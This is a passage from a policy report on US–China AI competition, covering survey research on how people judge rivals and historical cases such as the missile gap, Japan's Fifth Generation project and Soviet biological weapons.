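Quek found that each type of cost can make a signal more credible when the cost is high, and that reducible costs, which can be offset later, can do so even when they are low. If this holds for AI, governments may not need to begin with a painful sacrifice. A safety measure that later pays for itself might be enough, and companies would be much more willing to accept it.

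### Correcting the facts

Some Americans who think China is ahead in AI might want to hurry less if they learned that American models were better. In their report on the 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe called for a test of how accurate information about AI capabilities affects opinion. A fairly simple design would give some respondents a balanced summary of where each country leads and the rest an unrelated text, then ask both groups which country is ahead, what China wants, and whether the United States should accept less testing to move faster.

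The last question matters most, but the answers to it may barely change. Suppose 50% of people who think China is ahead want to hurry, compared with 40% of everyone else. If the summary persuaded all of the 36% in Pew's survey who think China is ahead, and the share of them who want to hurry fell to 40%, the share of all Americans who want to hurry would fall from 43.6% to 40%. Researchers would need about 3,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and more in practice, because a real correction would persuade only some of the people who think China is ahead.

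New information might even have the opposite effect. In Pomeroy's experiments, people who imagined leading the stronger country saw more threat, so Americans who learn that they are ahead won't necessarily relax. And in some models of AI races, both sides take more risks when they know exactly how close their rival is.

Facts about something other than strength might work better, but an experiment on American and Chinese opinion is discouraging. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about four things that scholars expect to calm a rivalry:

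- whether one can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones
- how much the two economies depend on each other
- nuclear weapons, which make war very costly for both
- the fact that each side's defences frighten the other

None of these seemed to reduce people's sense of threat easily. The last is close to perspective taking, and its failure suggests that telling people about the security dilemma isn't enough.

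Bell and Quek reminded people of these considerations rather than correcting a specific mistake. Most Americans already know that both countries have nuclear weapons, and a familiar fact is less likely to change minds than a surprising one. News that a Chinese laboratory had held back its best model for two months because it failed a safety test, for example, would be more surprising than a reminder that the two countries trade a lot. It would also give direct evidence of the rival's intentions. A fair test would use real events like this.

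Corrections can also increase hostility when the truth is unpleasant. An American who thinks most Chinese people admire the United States would probably like China less after seeing an accurate poll. Information about the other side's opinions reduces hostility only if people have overestimated the other side's hostility, and nobody can yet be sure that Americans have, because polls in China may not record what people really think. Researchers need a trustworthy figure for Chinese support for cooperation before they can correct American beliefs about it.

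### Calming the public at home

In national survey experiments in China, Samuel Chan and Quek tested the arguments that Chinese authorities use to restrain anti-foreign feeling. The arguments made people more likely to cooperate with a foreign rival but did not always change how they felt about it, according to the University of Hong Kong.

This is the reverse of what Powers and Strange found, where reassuring words changed beliefs but not policy preferences. The Chinese result is more useful for AI safety, because a joint test of a dangerous model needs enough people to tolerate it, even if they still dislike each other. The arguments worked less well on highly patriotic citizens, unless it was obvious to them that the government was trying to persuade them. Disagreeing with the government can be risky in China, so some of these patriots may have been obeying more than they were convinced.

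Chinese leaders may also have more room to compromise than outsiders think. In a 2015 survey experiment on territorial disputes, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston gave Chinese respondents different reasons for a leader backing down. Approval rose when the leader said that China was a peaceful nation, that conflict would harm its development, or that the United Nations would mediate. It fell when he backed down in response to American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. A Chinese leader might similarly find it easier to defend limits on AI as protection for China's development than as a response to American pressure.

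During the trade war between the United States and China, John Koo and Quek found that the Chinese government could reduce public disapproval of backing down by describing the outcome as a win. American leaders could undermine that effect by claiming a win themselves, even if the United States had backed down. Treasury Secretary Bessent's remark that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead may have reassured Americans, but it probably made the talks harder for Chinese officials to defend at home.

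### Do groups change their minds?

Governments usually judge a rival in meetings, where new information may have less effect. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes ran a large experiment on how groups and individuals assess an adversary's resolve, or determination to stand firm. Groups began with significantly higher estimates than individuals did and changed them less after receiving new information, including costly signals. The researchers suggest that in small groups the first impression may matter more than any later signal.

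This could affect AI policy. Suppose an official working alone thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is determined to race. Beijing then offers to admit inspectors, which he thinks a government is twice as likely to do if it isn't determined to race. His estimate should fall to 33%. For a committee that starts at 60%, the same evidence should lower the estimate to 43%. If the committee moves only half that far, it ends at 51%. The official would now choose care in the stag hunt, while the committee would still rush.

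A group may be right to change its mind slowly. If its members together know more than one person does, a single new fact should count for less. A high estimate of a rival's resolve can also prevent a war, because leaders are less likely to start a confrontation if they expect the other side to stand firm. In AI, the same estimate would more often do harm, because a government that expects its rival to race whatever happens has little reason to make an offer or believe one.

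Career worries could further slow changes of opinion. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed more than 50 American foreign policy professionals and surveyed nearly 500 about China. Their opinions were noticeably diverse, but many saw some "groupthink" or "hawkflation" in their community, and about a quarter of those surveyed mentioned professional pressure. Officials who have privately become less worried about Beijing may therefore keep quiet. The chair of a meeting could check for this by asking everyone to write down an estimate of the threat before the discussion and again a day later.

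### What would make a Chinese offer convincing?

Suppose Beijing announces that a leading laboratory will delay a model until it passes a safety test, and that American experts may watch the test. The announcement alone would probably do little to reassure Washington, because words reassured the experts in Powers and Strange's experiment only when the country already behaved well. The delay would be more likely to help if it were long enough for the laboratory to lose customers but short enough for Beijing to risk. If China carelessly released another model the same month, the offer might not help at all.

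The offer would probably have most effect on people without firm opinions. It would be better for a committee to hear the news before its members settled on a first estimate. An American president who wanted the offer to succeed would let Chinese leaders describe it as their own idea. For his advisers, asking the doubters to put themselves in Beijing's position could work if the discussion was about avoiding accidents, which both governments want to do. But if it was about who would be ahead when the delay ended, the doubters might well become more suspicious.

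## What happened when earlier technological rivals were misjudged?

Experiments on how people judge a rival last minutes or hours, but twentieth-century governments sometimes misjudged a rival's technology for years. Most of their own programmes continued after they learned the truth. The cases below cover what people believed, what evidence they had, what corrected them, and whether they then slowed down.

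### The German atomic bomb

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory of the American bomb project, warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs would be ready. He had seen no intelligence on German work, but assumed that German scientists knew as much as the Americans and might have started earlier.

Compton was right about what the Germans knew, but they thought a bomb would be much harder to build than the Americans did. They decided not to make the bomb a priority at about the time he wrote. They also thought the Americans were very unlikely to succeed, so each side misjudged the other. Compton's fear seems to have been sincere, though it also supported his request for a faster American programme.

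By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German atomic bomb project was making no real progress. The British could easily follow the movements of Germany's leading nuclear physicist, Werner Heisenberg, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely but would not rely on that while any doubt remained. A German bomb would have been so terrible that even a small chance of one seemed to justify continuing the American project.

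Better evidence came in November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, when an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote years later that his team had found "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the US Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time, he was less certain and kept looking for confirmation until the spring of 1945.

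The American project did not slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory and later said he had lost his reason for being there, though he may have had other motives. None of his colleagues followed him. The United States tested a bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and in August 1945 it dropped two on Japan.

Officials were thinking about Japan well before Strasbourg. In June 1943 Vannevar Bush, the chief adviser on wartime science to President Roosevelt, told the president that the emphasis of the programme would change if Japan were the target. A year later Secretary of War Henry Stimson spoke to congressmen about the race with Germany in the past tense. Fear of a German bomb had persuaded the government to build the laboratories and factories, and by the time that fear faded, officials had another use for them. If the United States had been at war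 only with Germany, the news from Strasbourg might have mattered more.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) that could reach the United States, and then launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Time's *What About the Missile Gap?* warned that even a three-to-one Soviet lead might be an underestimate.

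The table shows how many ICBM launchers American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have. Most of the figures come from an internal CIA history, Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap* (1975).

| Estimate | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| Most agencies, June 1961 | 50–100 | 150–300 |
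| Air Force, June 1961 | At least 120 | 550 |
| Most agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 91 |

The early estimates rested on little evidence. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June repeated the claim as fact, although analysts had found no launch sites outside the test ranges. Soviet engineers kept testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, so analysts assumed that the armed forces would deploy it widely. But the missile was cumbersome, and for that reason Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

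Intelligence officers disagreed about what the missing launch sites meant. CIA analysts estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, and they found no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that American spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. Its intelligence chief also believed that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, while most of the other agencies thought that cost and risk would hold them back. Although officials often infer a rival's aims from its strength, his belief about Soviet aims may have led the Air Force to a higher estimate of Soviet strength.

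Money may also have raised estimates of the Soviet missile force. Parkinson and Potter remark that the armed services' dissents in the August 1960 estimate served their own short-term interests. The Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest forecast of the Soviet force. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. But Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defence in 1961, insisted in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the Air Force had made its estimate in good faith.

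Several kinds of evidence corrected the error. An American satellite took the first usable photographs of the Soviet Union from space in August 1960, and by the following summer sharper ones showed where the Soviet armed forces were deploying ICBMs. Oleg Penkovskiy, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence spying for the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. That September, U.S. intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, although the Air Force still thought there were about 50, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

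The Soviet Union still looked dangerous in the new estimate, which put the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe, at 250 to 300. That was about the same as before, so the agencies had been roughly right about these missiles, though badly wrong about the longer-range ones.

The public learned about the mistake slowly. The Eisenhower administration could not publish its evidence without revealing how it spied on the Soviet Union, according to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the supposed missile gap. Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that officials did not tell Kennedy about the CIA's doubts until he took office. If Day is right, Kennedy could have known that the claim was doubtful when he made it.

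### Did the United States build fewer missiles?

The correction slowed the growth of the American missile force but did not stop it. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reviewed McNamara's budget two months after the September estimate. The United States had already ordered 600 of its new Minuteman ICBMs. The Air Force wanted 600 more in the next budget, and McNamara proposed 100. Most of Kennedy's reviewers thought even McNamara's programme was larger than the country needed on purely military grounds, especially given the new intelligence.

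The reviewers also asked whether a larger American force might lead the Soviet Union to build a larger force than it otherwise would. They called the question difficult and suggested stressing in public that American growth was slowing. They expected resistance at home, because many Americans believed that security required ever more missiles.

By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on submarines, according to McNamara's *Mutual Deterrence* speech (1967). Kennedy's advisers already knew that the missile gap did not exist when 600 Minuteman missiles were on order, so at least 400 were added after that. McNamara defended planning for the "worst plausible case", but he admitted that with more accurate information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. He thought the American build-up must have affected Soviet plans too. By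 the end of the decade the Soviet Union had about as many ICBMs as the United States.

The extra missiles added little even by the government's own calculations. In December 1963 the budget director, Gordon, sent President Johnson a table of what different Minuteman forces could do in a nuclear war. On the government's main assumptions, increasing the force from 950 to 1,400 missiles would have raised Soviet deaths from 158 million to 165 million. Gordon wrote in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* that more and more people accepted that further additions would soon serve "no useful purpose". He thought Congress and the public might now tolerate slower growth if the president strongly supported it.

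Fear of a gap was only one reason the United States built these missiles. The Soviet Union was building its own, Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to war over Berlin and Cuba, and each armed service wanted new weapons. Without the false estimates, the United States would presumably still have built hundreds of missiles, but it might have ordered fewer at the start, and McNamara would then have had a smaller programme to defend.

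### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The closest precedent for today's rivalry over AI involved Japan, an ally. In October 1981, Japanese officials and researchers showed foreign visitors in Tokyo a ten-year plan to build "fifth generation" computers that would reason and converse with people. Nobody had built such a machine, but many foreigners found the plan believable because Japan already sold excellent cars and memory chips.

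According to *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, European government delegations concluded from the conference that Japan had a fundamentally better way of organising industrial research, and that the project could make it the world leader in computer products. The European Commission responded with ESPRIT, a joint research programme, and Britain set up the Alvey programme, which brought companies and universities together.

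In the United States, companies formed a research consortium, and in 1983 the Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade. Donahue's *The Next Generation Computer* describes the initiative as a response to the Japanese project. That was partly true, but military researchers also wanted driverless vehicles and electronic assistants for pilots, and would probably have asked for some of the money without Japan. The Japanese plan gave them a good argument in Congress.

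Japan spent about $400 million on the project. Its engineers built computers that ran many steps of logical reasoning at once, and the project trained a generation of researchers. But it missed many of its goals, and Japanese industry did not want much of what it produced. In 1992 the government offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so much faster and cheaper that few customers needed specialised ones. The Japanese planners had also chosen to program computers with rules of logic, whereas the systems that now converse with people learned mostly from enormous amounts of text.

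Foreign observers had to wait for the results of Japanese research to learn that Japan was not ahead, because a satellite cannot photograph a research plan. By then the Alvey programme had ended, and the Defense Department had cut much of its AI spending, largely because American AI research had disappointed too. ESPRIT continued into the late 1990s. None of the three seems to have stopped because officials discovered their mistake about Japan.

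Not all of the money was wasted, so a mistaken belief about a rival can evidently lead to some useful spending. Before the Tokyo conference, companies and universities in different European countries had almost no contact with one another. Afterward, joint research became the normal way for governments to fund the field. This account comes from an evaluation in the project's own archive, which had a reason to present the project as influential.

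### Biological weapons after 1969

On November 25, 1969, Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States. The army had a large laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site in Utah (Tucker and Mahan, 2009, *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*). Nixon said he had based his policy on the facts "rather than on our fears". American officials thought nuclear weapons were enough to deter a biological attack, so he did not need to trust Moscow.

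The Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee, by contrast, approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Four months later the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had removed on-site verification from the British draft in the final negotiations, so nobody had the right to inspect sites for compliance.

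One reason for the expansion seems to have been a mistaken image of the United States. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a government study written for Nixon's decision, noted an expectation in Soviet documents that NATO would use biological weapons in a war. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who interviewed former Soviet weapons scientists for a history of the programme, think many Soviet officials never believed that the Americans had ended theirs. Those officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they thought the United States was doing the same, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012).

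The United States had encouraged this belief with a secret deception campaign in the late 1960s, which falsely implied that it had a hidden biological weapons programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake". They say only that it may have reinforced what Soviet officials already believed.

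Even without the deception, Nixon's announcement was weak evidence, since a government with a hidden programme would have said the same. American officials also considered the weapon unnecessary, so giving it up was a small sacrifice that did little to show sincerity. Soviet officials who intended to sign the convention and break it may have expected Washington to do the same.

But fear may not have been the main cause. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, also points to how the Soviet military acquired weapons and to how far Soviet biologists had fallen behind the West in genetics. The biologists could get money for genetic engineering by presenting it as a military need, which he calls playing "the military card". The expansion of the Soviet program fits the spiral model if officials were really afraid, and the deterrence model if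 they saw an advantage in cheating.

The surviving evidence can't settle this. The official records remain secret, and most of what historians know comes from scientists in the civilian part of the programme, who lacked the clearance to learn why the leadership made its decisions. They may also prefer to remember their work as a defence against the Americans.

In December 1991, a delegation of Soviet experts visited former American weapons sites. One member, Kanatjan Alibekov, then a senior manager in the Soviet programme, later said he had found no weapons work. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, ordered the Soviet programme to end. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, so the visit can't have been the main reason for his order. Zilinskas believes that parts of the programme survive in Russia.

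### Ronald Reagan and the war scare

In March 1984, Ronald Reagan asked his ambassador in Moscow whether Soviet leaders "really fear us" or were only making propaganda. The National Security Archive (2014), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, concludes that they were afraid and were also making propaganda.

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British, reported that Soviet officials saw it as a possible prelude to an attack. Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021) reports that senior CIA officials dismissed the fear as propaganda for more than a year. A presidential advisory board later took it more seriously and found that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger", according to History News Network's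 *The 1983 War Scare Declassified. Reagan was really scared*. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

Reagan's diary is the best evidence of what he thought at the time. On November 16, two days after returning from Asia, he wrote about setting up direct contact with Moscow outside the bureaucracy, according to another National Security Archive collection. On November 18 he wrote that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended one. In a speech the following January, he stressed what ordinary Americans and Russians had in common. In December 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all of both countries' intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

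The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Able Archer at 35* (2018) attributes the avoidance of a grave miscalculation largely to Reagan's growing doubt that Soviet fear was just propaganda. The testimony of his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, only partly supports this. In 1988, according to War on the Rocks, McFarlane told intelligence officials that Reagan thought the Soviets were either strangely paranoid or faking fear to intimidate him. In 2009, he recalled that Reagan had been thinking about the Soviet reaction during his trip to Asia. This later account fits Reagan's diary better, although McFarlane gave the 1988 one closer to the events.

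Reagan may also have changed his tone for reasons unrelated to Able Archer. He had watched a television film about nuclear war that October and found it deeply depressing. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had wanted more contact with Moscow for some time. Reagan was also about to run for re-election, and three years of military build-up let him negotiate with more confidence.

Reagan's softer view did not slow the weapons programmes either. The United States deployed new Pershing II missiles in West Germany by the end of 1983, as planned. According to the Nuclear Museum, a KGB document put their flight time to distant Soviet targets at four to six minutes. Reagan also kept funding missile defence research, and in 1986 he refused Gorbachev's request to confine it to the laboratory.

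The 1987 treaty may have resulted more from a change in Moscow than from Reagan's change of view. In 1981 Reagan had proposed a "zero-zero" agreement to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and Soviet leaders had rejected it. The treaty closely resembled that offer. If his change of view had been enough, he might have reached an agreement with Gorbachev's predecessor in 1984, but he had to wait for a Soviet leader who wanted to spend less on weapons and would accept inspectors. His new belief that the Soviets were afraid probably made it easier for him to take Gorbachev seriously.

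### What the cases have in common

In most of these cases the correction came late. Compton's warning helped start an industry, and the United States had ordered 600 Minuteman missiles before its agencies accepted the satellite evidence. By then, ending a programme would have meant closing factories, dismissing workers and admitting a mistake. A government that has not placed its orders can change course more easily, so an accurate account of Chinese AI would probably matter more to an official who is still deciding whether to start a crash programme than to one who already runs it.

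The kind of evidence also mattered. Photographs, captured documents and a well-placed spy changed estimates because they were hard for the rival to fake. No comparable evidence could show Soviet officials that American laboratories had really stopped making biological weapons. Advanced AI is more like biological weapons than missiles in that it is hard to prove that work has stopped.

The American biological weapons programme is the only one of these that a government ended outright while the rivalry was still intense. Nixon ended it because his advisers had concluded that the weapons were of little use to the United States, and he did so without correcting his image of the Soviet Union. People who want a country to give up a dangerous technology may therefore be able to argue that it is of little use to that country, which requires no trust in the rival.

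These cases concern how many weapons or computers governments paid for. A government could build too many missiles while testing each one carefully, so none of the cases shows whether fear of a rival leads developers to skip safety checks.

The five cases also can't show how often governments misjudge their rivals. Four of them are well known because somebody made a mistake. Ten errors would make much the same chapter whether governments had judged a hundred rival programmes or twelve. Governments also sometimes underestimate a rival. American experts expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953 at the earliest, according to the historian Vince Houghton, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949.
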